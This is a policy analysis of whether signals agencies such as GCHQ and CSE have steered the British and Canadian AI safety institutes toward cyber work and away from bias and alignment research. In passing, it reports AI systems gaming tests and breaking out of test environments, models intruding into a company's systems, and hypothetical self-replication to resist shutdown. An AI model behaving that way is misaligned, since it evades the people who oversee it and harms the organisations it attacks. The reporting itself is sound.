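# Signals intelligence agencies and government AI safety research: the criticisms and the case for their involvement

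## The agencies, the institutes and the claims in dispute

A signals intelligence agency is a state body that intercepts communications and defends government networks. Britain's is GCHQ (Government Communications Headquarters) and Canada's is CSE (the Communications Security Establishment). Since 2023 each country has also set up a government institute to study the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The British institute works with national security agencies and employs people who came from them, and a former GCHQ official served as its interim director. Critics say such ties steer public research towards the concerns of spies and cyber defenders. Supporters say nobody can test frontier models properly without people from those fields.

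### GCHQ, CSE and their cyber centres

The *Intelligence Services Act 1994* gives GCHQ two jobs. First, it may monitor, make use of or interfere with electromagnetic and other emissions, and the equipment that produces them, to obtain information. Second, it gives advice and assistance on cryptography and on protecting information. GCHQ may do the first job only for national security, for the country's economic well-being in relation to people abroad, or to help prevent or detect serious crime. The Act does not limit the advisory job to these purposes, and an amendment lets GCHQ advise companies and the general public as well as government. On the face of the Act, GCHQ therefore needs no new power to advise a government AI institute or an AI company on security.

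GCHQ works under a Secretary of State, in practice the Foreign Secretary, who also appoints its Director. The Director reports to the Prime Minister every year and must ensure that GCHQ discloses only what its functions or criminal proceedings require. Non-disclosure is therefore GCHQ's default on every subject, including AI. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament lists GCHQ on its *Useful Links* page as one of the seven organisations it oversees.

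The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), set up in 2016, is the outward-facing part of GCHQ. The government's page for the *National Cyber Security Centre* describes it as a bridge between industry and government that provides advice, guidance and help in managing cyber incidents. Its *2020 Annual Review* calls the centre "a part of GCHQ" and the country's technical authority for cyber threats. An AI researcher who works with the NCSC is therefore working with GCHQ, though with its advisory side, and much of the argument is about how much that distinction matters.

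CSE does much the same two jobs for Canada and answers to the Minister of National Defence. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (the Cyber Centre) is part of CSE and is roughly equivalent to NCSC.

### The two institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, began in November 2023 inside a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Ministers created it through a policy paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), rather than an Act of Parliament. Its job is to run evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do or can be made to do), do its own safety research, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. It is not a regulator and is not responsible for decisions to release models. AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding,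 more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release.

Official sources disagree about which department the institute now belongs to. The government's page for the *AI Security Institute* places it in the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. At the end of November 2026, the institute's own website still placed it in DSIT, in the footer of the page containing its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Both departments are civilian, but the Cabinet Office also contains the National Security Secretariat and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, so a move there would bring the institute closer to the government's security and intelligence staff without putting it under GCHQ.

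The line between civilian and security departments was never very sharp. The Cabinet Office's *National security guide* has chapters on both DSIT and GCHQ, but it also has chapters on the education and pensions departments, so inclusion is weak evidence that intelligence agencies run a department.

AISI answers to Parliament through ministers and the ordinary select committees, and it is not on the Intelligence and Security Committee's list. One of those select committees, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026), wrote to AISI's director in September that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The delay could mean that AISI is closed to scrutiny or simply that it was busy.

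Canada's institute is younger and much smaller. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), it has an initial budget of C$50 million over five years and is housed in the industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. One stream funds outside researchers, and the National Research Council runs government projects through a second. The announcement does not mention CSE, but it gives cyber security as an example of a government priority for the second stream.

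The public record on formal links between AISI and the agencies is thin. In 2023 DSIT planned for the institute to draw on the expertise of "the defence and national security community" when assessing risks of that kind. A New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026 described AISI as working with national security agencies to identify and prepare for emerging threats. In October 2026 the institute and NCSC were among the four bodies behind the Cabinet Office press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). This cooperation does not give GCHQ a vote on AISI's budget or research agenda, although national security figures sit on the institute's advisory board alongside machine-learning researchers.

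### What the researchers study

Much of the dispute is about which risks get attention, and four terms recur in it.

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. The New York Times described a test in which AISI staff sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe for anthrax. Someone who did the same in order to make anthrax would be misusing the chatbot.

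Societal harms come from ordinary use of AI and can occur without anyone intending them. For example, a recruitment tool might rank women lower because a firm's past hires were mostly men.

Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. A coding assistant that is asked to fix a program but deletes the failing tests is misaligned in a small way.

Loss of control means that people can no longer oversee, correct or stop an AI system, for example because it copies itself to other machines when its operators try to shut it down. DSIT's list of things to test for included self-replication from the start, along with deceiving human operators and adapting to their attempts to intervene.

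These categories overlap, as events in 2026 showed. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* recounts OpenAI's admission that a combination of its own models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reached its production database. This was a cyber attack, but its cause looks more like a failure of alignment or control, since the attackers were the models themselves. British ministers responded by assigning both kinds of institution to the problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has NCSC, AISI and the digital and culture department working together on ways to contain incidents that involve AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own). Anyone who counts projects to find out whether cyber work or control work has grown at the other's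 expense has to decide how to classify this one, and the result may depend on that choice.

### Safety, security and securitisation

The institute's 2023 founding paper separately defines "safety" and "security", the two words that have appeared in the institute's name. It defines AI safety as "the understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI". These harms may be deliberate or accidental, may affect one person or the whole world, and may be physical, psychological, social or economic. AI security, which is far narrower, means protecting AI models, and systems that contain them, from malicious attackers who would disrupt, damage or steal them or leak information about them.

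On those definitions, all four terms above belong to safety, which covers both bias and terrorists' use of chatbots. Security covers attacks on the AI system itself, such as the theft of a model's files or the sabotage of its training data. DSIT put both safety and security in scope in 2023.

The word "security" in the institute's present name must have a broader meaning than this narrow one. When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, explained the renaming, he spoke of protecting citizens from people who would "use AI against our institutions, democratic values, and way of life", as quoted in TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. This use of AI to attack the nation is close to what the 2023 paper called misuse. Later that month Kyle broadened the meaning again in a letter that he promised to place in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament,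 warning that risks may also come "from the models themselves". So a reader who meets "AI security" in a British document after February 2025 has to check whether it refers to the narrow sense, to misuse, or to risks from the models themselves.

The French word *sécurité* can mean either safety or security, as can the Chinese *anquan* (Guo and Zhang, 2026). In the English version of Canada's announcement, the minister's quoted remarks refer to the "Canadian Institute for Artificial Intelligence Security", probably because somebody translated them from French. Guo and Zhang's *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* maps which words occur near one another in policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China. It found that "safety" was associated with health in the European texts, robustness in the American ones and stability in the Chinese ones. The study covers vocabulary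 rather than what officials do, and it leaves out Britain and Canada, but it gives a reason to be wary of inferring an institute's research programme from its name.

Many of the critics fear what scholars call securitisation. Guo and Zhang take the idea from the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who argued in 1998 that security is a status and not an objective condition. An issue acquires that status only when somebody succeeds in presenting it as an existential threat that calls for extraordinary measures, so a speech alone does not securitise it. In practice, securitisation changes who decides the issue and by what rules. For instance, ministers and officials with clearances might decide it without open debate.

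Narayan's speech of October 2026 is a borderline case. According to ITPro, he called Britain's dependence on AI from abroad "a question of national security, also a question of democratic power". The reference to national security fits the theory, but the reference to democratic power and his promise to legislate where necessary belong to ordinary politics. He was also an elected minister, and there is no sign that a signals agency wrote the speech.

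### What each side claims

The critics make four claims, and it helps to keep them apart because different evidence bears on each.

- Research narrows to cyber attacks and other misuse, because those are what security agencies understand and want. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* is an example of this reading, with the new criminal misuse team as its main exhibit.
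- Secrecy grows. The New York Times report found that AISI publishes research but also keeps a lot of it private, for certain government agencies and companies only.
- Alignment loses. Money and talent that could go into making advanced systems controllable go into tests of what hackers can do with them.
- Societal harms lose. Discrimination, loss of privacy and similar problems drop down the list because they do not look like threats to the state.

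The claim about narrowing can be true even if the two about losing are false. If the total budget grows, cyber work can take a larger share while alignment research holds steady or expands, so a new cyber team is not proof that other work lost resources. There is also some evidence that alignment remains a concern at AISI, which lists alignment and control among its research areas. AISI wrote to the Prime Minister in November 2026 about AI capabilities outrunning people's ability to oversee them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, but the letter does not establish how much funding alignment research receives.

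The defenders' main claim is that serious testing of frontier models needs intelligence expertise and security clearances (official permission, after background checks, to see secret information). DSIT said in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations on national security questions, because these "require access to very sensitive knowledge". To judge whether a model's help with an attack is worrying, a tester needs to know which steps of the attack are hard, and some of that knowledge is secret.

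This argument is persuasive, but it supports using government testers with clearances and doesn't show that they should come from GCHQ or CSE. A civilian institute can employ cleared staff, and signals agencies, which know about networks and codes, have no obvious advantage on pathogens or nerve agents. The defenders' claim is also compatible with everything the critics say, since intelligence staff might be indispensable for some tests and still shift the whole institute's focus towards the subjects they know best.

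### When to blame an agency

Most published critics attack a turn to "national security" and seldom name GCHQ or CSE. TechRadar reported in a headline that the UK was dropping "safety" in a pivot to cyber security, a decision made by a minister. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, was criticising ministers and companies when she complained in October 2026 that the government's plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Readers often infer the signals agencies' influence. They see that a government AI institute has intelligence staff and priorities that look like an intelligence agency's, and conclude that the staff must have caused the priorities.

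That inference needs more support than it usually gets. To put a change down to a signals agency, three conditions should hold:

1. There is a channel of influence, meaning a definite route by which the agency could have affected the work. A secondment, a joint team, a seat on a board or control over who gets a clearance would all do. A shared interest in cyber security would not.
2. Something changed after the channel opened, in research topics, hiring, money or publication. If AISI was already doing the thing in 2023, a GCHQ official who arrived later did not start it.
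3. No other cause was sufficient to produce the change without the agency.

The last condition matters most. The most common alternative cause is a minister's decision, as with the 2025 renaming, which Kyle decided on and announced himself. Another is the models' growing capabilities. Once models can break into company networks, any competent testing body will spend more time on cyber attacks, whoever its director used to work for. A third is access to the models. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the Trump administration for a time blocked testing bodies outside the United States from American frontier models, so a British agency could not have been the reason for whatever AISI failed to test in those months.

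The test is strict, which favours the agencies. GCHQ advises ministers in private. If a minister acted on a GCHQ briefing that nobody outside will read for decades, the public record would show only a ministerial decision, and the third condition would fail even though the agency had been behind the decision. A claim that fails the test is therefore unproven, though it may still be true. Secrecy also hampers the defenders. They would need to point to particular tests that AISI could not have run without the agencies' people or secrets, and they may not be free to describe them.

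## What happened to research on bias and other societal harms

Of the critics' four claims, the one about societal harms has the clearest evidence, because the minister Peter Kyle told Parliament in writing that the institute would not focus on bias when he renamed it in February 2025. Neither side's account fully describes what followed. AISI dropped bias from its published plans and nearly dropped privacy, but it kept research on manipulation and emotional dependence and added a strand on how society copes with widespread AI.

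### Three versions of the mandate

When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) founded the institute in November 2023, it listed societal impacts as one of four priorities for the first evaluations. This area covered psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation and persuasion, biased outputs and reasoning, effects on democracy and trust in institutions, and systemic discrimination. DSIT expected to run some of these tests after a model's release, using usage data and incident reports. It said the tests would build on the work of outside bodies, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, which later became one of the main critics. In its research plans, DSIT also suggested that the institute might develop ways to analyse training data for bias.

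DSIT hedged these plans with "likely" and "may". They are evidence of the institute's purpose, but much weaker evidence of what its staff did in the following 15 months.

On 24 February 2025, ten days after announcing the new name, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He said his department was dealing with those through a grant competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance (checking that AI systems are safe and fit for use). He wanted the institute to study the risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and the models themselves. He did not mention privacy, manipulation or psychological harm, so it was unclear from the letter whether the institute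 would still study them.

In May, the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* listed six kinds of risk to study. Four were cyber misuse, dual-use science (research skills that could also help make weapons), criminal misuse, and autonomous systems. The other two, societal resilience and human influence, cover much of what used to come under the societal heading.

| Harm | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, November 2023 | Kyle, February 2025 | AI Security Institute, May 2025 |
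|---|---|---|---|
| Biased outputs and discrimination | In scope | Outside the focus; left to other DSIT programmes | No entry |
| Privacy | In scope | No mention | Only within a study of whether chatbots can manipulate people into revealing personal information |
| Manipulation and persuasion | In scope | No mention | A research area of its own |
| Psychological effects | In scope | No mention | Emotional bonds with chatbots; effects of AI advice on wellbeing |
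| Democracy and trust in institutions | In scope | No mention | In part: hidden political influence, mass AI-generated content |
| Overreliance on AI and disruption to jobs | Not among the evaluation priorities | No mention | In scope, new for 2025 |
| Freedom of speech | No mention | Outside the focus | No entry |

The last row is odd because Kyle ruled out a subject that DSIT had never given the institute. This suggests that he was speaking to people who feared the institute might police speech, whether or not it had ever planned to.

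AISI's scientists might have dropped bias even if no minister had asked them to. AISI says it favours risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models make much worse, and that a government research body is well placed to reduce. Discrimination can be widespread, but it meets the second criterion less clearly because old and simple software also discriminates. Someone deciding how to use scarce frontier AI expertise might reasonably choose other risks. However, Kyle had settled the question before AISI published the criteria, so the agenda doesn't show what the scientists would have chosen.

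### The argument in February 2025

Ministers and officials gave several accounts of the renaming that don't quite agree. In the UK government's 14 February press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security from the start. Kyle's written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, described the new name as a better match for "the priorities they have always focussed on". He was blunter in a video clip published by Brooksl, saying he wanted to be honest with the public about the work the institute was actually doing.

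A DSIT spokesperson went further and told UKTN, a technology news site, that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute". The claim about bias is hard to reconcile with a box headed "Evaluation priorities" that includes biased outputs. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set up the institute, had also promised that it would explore every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

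Kyle made a more careful version of the government's case in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, where he said the institute's staff were scientists and not politicians, and were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". He has a point, because anyone who tests for bias has to choose between conflicting definitions of fairness, and mathematics can't settle which matters more. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a driving job, and 50 of the men but only 30 of the women hold the right licence. A program that shortlists every licence holder passes a test called equal opportunity, because it treats qualified people alike. It fails a test called statistical parity, which compares overall rates, because it shortlists 50 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women.

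But this is an argument against letting AISI impose a single definition. It could measure a model against several definitions and publish all the results, leaving regulators and Parliament to choose between them. AISI already makes comparable judgements, for instance when it decides which answers to a question about embezzlement count as substantial help to a criminal.

Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" to see bias explicitly cut from the AI Security Institute's scope. He said the government had promised to tackle a range of harms to people and society through the institute, and his main worry was that it might no longer have a plan to tackle them elsewhere. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI.

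Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations in AI development". He argued that security and transparency support each other, and that if government stops asking what data companies train their models on, the largest internet platforms will decide that for themselves. His complaint only partly fits what happened, because the founding paper proposed analysing training data for bias but gave the institute no power to make companies disclose that data.

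The Center for Data Innovation, part of the American technology think tank ITIF, objected to the rebranding on opposite grounds. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), the center's head of digital policy, Ayesha Bhatti, said Kyle should have turned the body into an "AI Solutions Institute" that spread good practice in using AI. She argued that the rebranding achieved little because the institute had always concentrated on extreme risks such as biological weapons and cyber threats. Bhatti had no wish to help Kyle, so her agreement with him about the institute's past is some evidence that his account is accurate.

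There is some evidence that the work did change, at least in what outside research AISI would fund. Meyer (2025) noted in a Fortune report, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, that the institute had invited grant applications on AI that manipulates public opinion and on AI that reinforces social biases when transport or emergency services use it. According to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the first grant fund under the new name instead offered researchers up to £200,000 each to protect critical industries, prevent misuse and keep AI systems under human oversight and control.

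Bias was probably a real part of the institute's remit but a small part of its work. In the remarks that reporters quoted, neither Birtwistle nor Dudfield named a bias study that the renaming stopped. Kyle mainly withdrew a promise to study bias, and perhaps future grants for that research, rather than closing an existing programme.

### Where bias research went

The critics would have had little to complain about if Kyle's two other routes had taken over the work on bias and other societal harms.

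The Fairness Innovation Challenge was not a replacement. DSIT launched it in 2023. The UK government's *AI Fairness Innovation Challenge winners announced* reports awards of up to £130,000 to each of four winners. The challenge ended in March 2025, the month after Kyle cited it as where his department was dealing with bias. The UK government's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) puts the total at just over £465,000. That is about 0.7 per cent of AISI's funding for one year.

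The projects produced useful work for the money. The clearest experiment came from Coefficient Systems, which studied software that sorts job applications. Its team made up 1,268 names that suggested different ethnic groups and sexes. For each of four jobs, it generated eight CVs that differed only in the name and asked language models to rank them, 200 times per job for each model. Any steady preference therefore had to come from the name. The team found racial and gender bias, but not in a consistent direction. One model favoured Black candidates and women for a human resources post, and Asian candidates and men for a senior software engineering post. An employer who tested that model on one job would have learned little about how it treated applicants for another.

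King's College London examined Foresight, a model that hospitals were trialling to predict cardiac arrest. On more than 10,000 patient records, it performed worse for people with short medical histories, who were often younger or emergency admissions. The hospital data also under-represented women, because clinicians identify cardiac arrest in women less often. The team redesigned the model and fed clinical guidelines into it, and clinicians then agreed with it in about 90 per cent of test cases. This agreement is encouraging, but it is an awkward measure of success because past clinical judgement was one source of the bias.

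The Alan Turing Institute tested FinBERT, a model that classifies financial news as positive or negative, and found no significant gap in its results between texts about richer and poorer parts of the world. Adding a strongly positive sentence or some large numbers could change the classification, but this looks more like vulnerability to manipulation than discrimination. The Open University studied its own system for predicting which of more than 200,000 students need help, and found gender and disability bias that varied between course modules.

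Three of these four systems were specialised tools. Only the CV project tested general-purpose language models, and nothing in the government's description of it suggests that the team saw any model before release. AISI is the one part of government that does see models before release, and Kyle separated bias research from that access by sending it elsewhere. A larger budget for the Fairness Innovation Challenge would not have provided that access.

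AI assurance, the second route, is harder to assess. Kyle described it as work to ensure that the economy adopts AI "safely and responsibly", but gave no funding figure or list of projects. Much of it consists of private firms selling checks on AI systems, a market that DSIT encourages. These firms can find bias when a customer pays them to look for it, but a job applicant rejected by an AI system is not the customer.

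### The societal research that AISI kept

The AI Security Institute (AISI) described societal resilience as a new activity for 2025 in its May agenda, so Meyer's conclusion that February that it was no longer watching societal risks turned out to be wrong, or at least too broad. Researchers would use statistics, interviews, case studies and field observation to track how businesses, organisations and individuals use AI. They wanted to study overreliance on AI, market instability when many AI agents trade or communicate with one another, economic damage from changes in the labour market, and the effects of AI-generated content on a mass scale. AISI said it would concentrate on sectors where people encounter AI in ways they can't necessarily control or consent to. Discrimination is not on the list, which is more noticeable because AISI's description of those sectors would cover a benefits office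 or a recruitment tool.

The human influence researchers mostly run laboratory studies with volunteers. They study people's vulnerability to open persuasion and deception, to one-sided emotional bonds with a chatbot, and to influence too slight for the user to notice. They also run surveys. One asked more than a thousand people how human-like a chatbot should be, and most British respondents agreed that AI should not express emotions and should disclose that it is not human. This measures opinion rather than harm, since people may say they dislike emotional chatbots and still become attached to one.

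Another study uses a game in which a detective chats with a target and tries to guess the target's gender. The target has instructions either to be honest or to deceive. AISI built a chatbot that can play both roles, so researchers can compare how well people and machines read and mislead others. Over repeated rounds, they hoped to learn which deceptive strategies the chatbot uses, how well it can get personal information out of people, and whether some groups of people are easier to fool. AISI chose an artificial setting so it could study deception without exposing anyone to real fraud, but this means success in the game may not carry over to a scam call or an election campaign.

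AISI had further studies planned, including one on whether people who take AI advice on health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off, and another on whether long contact with a chatbot that seeks a relationship changes what a person wants.

AISI often gives security reasons for this research. It called the deceptive behaviours in the guessing game a link in the chain that leads to loss of control, and said it would use its knowledge of persuasion to understand "social engineering" in cyber attacks, meaning tricks that get staff to hand over passwords. It also warned that large-scale manipulation could cause social instability. This could be seen as a mild form of the securitisation that critics fear, in which a societal harm is still studied because it helps researchers understand a threat. But the planned work on wellbeing and the concern with jobs don't fit that pattern.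 A link to national security seems to have helped some subjects survive without being a requirement for all of them.

The agenda lists no study, finished or planned, of whether frontier models treat people differently by race, sex or disability. It also lists no work on surveillance, or on models that reveal personal data from their training or help somebody identify a stranger. AISI warned that its lists were samples and that it could not publish the full scope of its research, so unlisted work may exist. However, a secret programme on discrimination seems unlikely, because a minister had told Parliament that the institute would not focus on it.

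### What Parliament's human rights committee found

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from all the main parties and both Houses of Parliament, reported on AI on 14 September 2026. Its findings cover almost exactly the harms missing from AISI's agenda. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the committee worried about discriminatory results from biased data and poor design, and about privacy, including AI's growing ability to identify people from supposedly anonymous data. It was also concerned about remedy, because people often don't know that AI played a part in a decision about them and so can't challenge it.

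The Joint Committee on Human Rights' press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, says that British law mostly applies when somebody uses an AI system, which places the burden on the user rather than the developer. Regulators cannot test a system before release or block one that carries unacceptable risks. AISI can test before release, but only because companies volunteer, and it has no statutory power. The bodies responsible for tackling discrimination therefore have no access to unreleased models, and Kyle's letter directs AISI, which does have access, to focus on something else.

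The government had defended this arrangement in February 2026, when Narayan, the AI minister, gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, published as *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He argued that discrimination is illegal whatever method produces it, and that equality and data protection law apply to a decision made by AI as much as to one made with older statistical methods. He said AISI adds to the regulators' work by understanding models in depth before release, and that it often talks to Ofcom, the communications regulator.

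Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, pointed out to Narayan that the Human Rights Act binds only public authorities, which leaves a possible gap for private companies. When she asked which regulators could stop a system before anyone used it, Narayan gave one example, the conditions that the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* sets for automated decisions. He accepted that regulators check compliance afterwards for most other harms.

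Not every witness agreed with the committee. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, told it that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". If that is right, enforcing existing law could close some of the gap. But enforcement would do little about bias that a regulator cannot see until a system is already making decisions about people.

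Birtwistle's question from February 2025 was still open. At the October 2025 session where he gave evidence, the committee heard that the government had announced no plans to address the broad range of current AI risks, according to UK Parliament's transcript. The government's reply to the September report was due by 14 November 2026, according to *AI & Human Rights*, which Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026) wrote for the law firm Brabners. The deadline passed with no commitments, according to *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, a page by Privacy International, a campaign group that had given evidence and wants the law changed.

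The committee proposed a new AI Act and a statutory body that could test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones. On this view, AISI's narrower focus matters less, because a regulator with powers over every sector could look for discrimination even if AISI did not.

### Who took bias out

Kyle is the obvious source of the change, and he said he reached his view after six or seven months of working with the institute. A technology secretary can redirect a unit of his own department without anyone else's consent, so his decision was enough to produce the result. This does not settle who or what influenced him.

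Meyer thought Britain was aligning itself with President Trump, who on returning to office had revoked his predecessor's order on AI safeguards, including protections for civil liberties. Days before Kyle spoke, Vice President JD Vance had told the AI summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Britain and the United States then both declined to sign the summit's declaration. Many observers expected the American refusal because the text referred to inclusive AI, and the administration was hostile to diversity programmes. Kyle ruled out bias and freedom of speech by name, although freedom of speech had never been in the remit. Meyer's explanation fits that decision better than a simple wish to study weapons does.

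Other evidence points away from American influence. Kyle told the Munich conference in the same week that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", which a minister who only wanted to please Vance would probably not have said. Meyer wrote that the institute no longer seemed to be concentrating on AI running out of control, but Kyle said in that speech that its scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. The British government also said it had not signed in Paris because the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with harder questions about national security. American influence on the wording seems likely, but nobody has produced a message or a witness to show it.

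The refusal in Paris explains little by itself. The same government made both decisions in the same week, and ministers may have had the same reasons for both.

The February documents do show that the signals agencies have a channel of influence. The government said that the institute would build on NCSC's expertise, and Hogarth welcomed a "deepening partnership with the national security community". AISI was more specific in its May agenda, saying that its list of risk areas might change as it gathered views from governments, society and "national security" on emerging risks. Security bodies therefore have a say, alongside others, in AISI's priorities.

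None of this connects an agency with the removal of bias research. NCSC appears in the announcements as a source of knowledge about cyber attacks. The new criminal misuse team's partner was the Home Office, and the partner for the work on dual-use science was the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. Neither is a signals agency. It is hard to see what GCHQ would gain from stopping a few grants on biased software, unless the aim was to free money and staff for cyber work, and Kyle did not present the change as a saving. GCHQ may have advised him in private, but as things stand, the claim that it pushed bias research aside fails the third condition for blaming an agency, because a minister's decision was enough to bring about the change without GCHQ.

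Ministers' views on which societal harms matter have continued to change since. In his February 2026 evidence, Narayan welcomed a "very helpful shift" in international discussion, away from abstract long-term risks and towards harms that people experience now. He gave child safety and violence against women and girls as examples.

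## Whether cyber work has displaced alignment research

Most of the public evidence is against the claim that cyber work has displaced alignment research at AISI. Kyle told Parliament that the institute would not focus on bias, but no minister is known to have told it to stop working on alignment, so any support for the claim has to come from what the institute has done since. AISI publishes far more about cyber attacks than it did in 2024, but it also publishes far more about alignment, and it runs a £27 million grant programme for alignment research. The critics have a stronger argument when they ask what kind of alignment research a body built around security testing will do.

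### What AISI has published

In mid-November 2026 UK AISI's blog listed 97 posts, dating from February 2024 to 26 October 2026. The table below puts each post under one subject, judging by its title and summary. AISI's own labels are little help with this. For example, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) appears under "Organisation". The sorting rule is to go by the question a post asks, whatever the setting:

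- Cyber and crime: how well models carry out or help with attacks and crimes, and how defenders can use them.
- Alignment, control and autonomy: what models do that nobody asked for, and whether people can monitor, contain or correct them. A study of this kind goes here even if it came out of a cyber test.
- Safeguards: defences that stop people from misusing or tampering with a model, and ways around those defences.
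- Methods: how to measure models, tests that span several subjects, and forecasts of general ability.
- Organisation: partnerships, progress reports and plans. Posts about grants go under the subject of the research instead.

The columns divide at 14 February 2025 (when the institute was renamed), 1 September 2025 and 1 September 2026. The year from September 2025 matters most here because Adam Beaumont, the interim director who had come from GCHQ, ran the institute for some of those months. The list gives no date for 27 posts, including most of those on cyber attacks, but their order in the list shows which column each belongs in, except for one methods post from August or September 2026, which is in the last column.

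| Subject | Before 14 February 2025 | 14 February to 31 August 2025 | September 2025 to August 2026 | Since 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber and crime | 1 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Chemical and biological | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Alignment, control and autonomy | 1 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| Society and influence | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Methods | 12 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Organisation | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
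| All posts | 25 | 15 | 49 | 8 |

Four older notices appear only on UK AISI's page of organisational news. Adding them would change nothing except the organisation row.

Posts on cyber and crime grew fastest. Excluding organisational posts, they rose from one of 13 (8 per cent) in the six and a half months after the renaming to 11 of 39 (28 per cent) in the following twelve months. But posts on alignment, control and autonomy also grew, from three (23 per cent) to 13 (33 per cent).

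Methods was the subject that shrank, from 12 posts in the first year to five in the year from September 2025, and from 71 per cent of research posts to 13 per cent. Safeguards also lost share after August 2025, dropping from 15 per cent to 10 per cent, but only because other subjects grew. AISI still published on it about as often as before, roughly one post every three months.

The sorting rule favours alignment in some close cases. Four posts from the year to August 2026 could reasonably go under cyber instead. They deal with models that cheat in cyber tests, agents that break out of their test environments, what an agent can find out about the people testing it, and the security incident of July 2026. Moving all four would put cyber and crime clearly ahead, with 15 posts to alignment's nine. Even under this sorting, the least favourable to alignment, alignment's share would be 23 per cent,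 the same as in the previous period, and its monthly rate would still have risen.

Eight posts are too few to support any conclusion about the period since September 2026, so the zero in the top row doesn't show that AISI has stopped studying cyber attacks.

Counting posts has larger problems. A quick test of a new model and a year-long study both count as one. The count also leaves out secret work. The table's row for chemical and biological risks is empty until October 2026, although AISI was testing models for dangerous chemical and biological abilities by May 2024. A year later, the AI Security Institute listed dual-use science as a priority in its agenda but declined to describe the work. Some cyber research is probably missing for the same reason, particularly work AISI does with security partners. Alignment work has fewer obvious reasons to be secret, so the table probably understates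 cyber's share.

### Money and staff

AISI does not break down its £66 million annual spending figure or its staff total by subject, so posts matter more as evidence. Its technical staff has roughly tripled since May 2024, when it had some 30 researchers, so cyber and alignment work could both have grown, though not necessarily equally.

The clearest financial evidence against displacement is the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. In February 2026, a year after the renaming, UK AISI announced the fund's first 60 projects and said that new partners had brought total funding to £27 million. If all of it went to those projects, the average would be £450,000, nearly the cost of the government's entire Fairness Innovation Challenge. An institute that was abandoning alignment would be unlikely to run a fund of this size. However, the total includes contributions from partners, including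 Canada, and isn't an annual sum, so it can't be used to calculate the share of AISI's budget spent on alignment.

In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million as part of a package that also included £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report carried by The Straits Times. AFP did not say how the £120 million would be split by subject or how many years it would cover. It would nearly triple AISI's budget if spent in one year, or raise it by a little under half if spread over four.

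The government's reasons for the package do lean towards misuse. In its statement, it cited resilience to "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats", and Narayan also gave cyber attacks and biological risks as his examples. Alignment could come under "emerging" threats, but nothing in the statement indicates that it was a priority. If the critics turn out to be right about money, it will probably be because of how AISI divides this sum.

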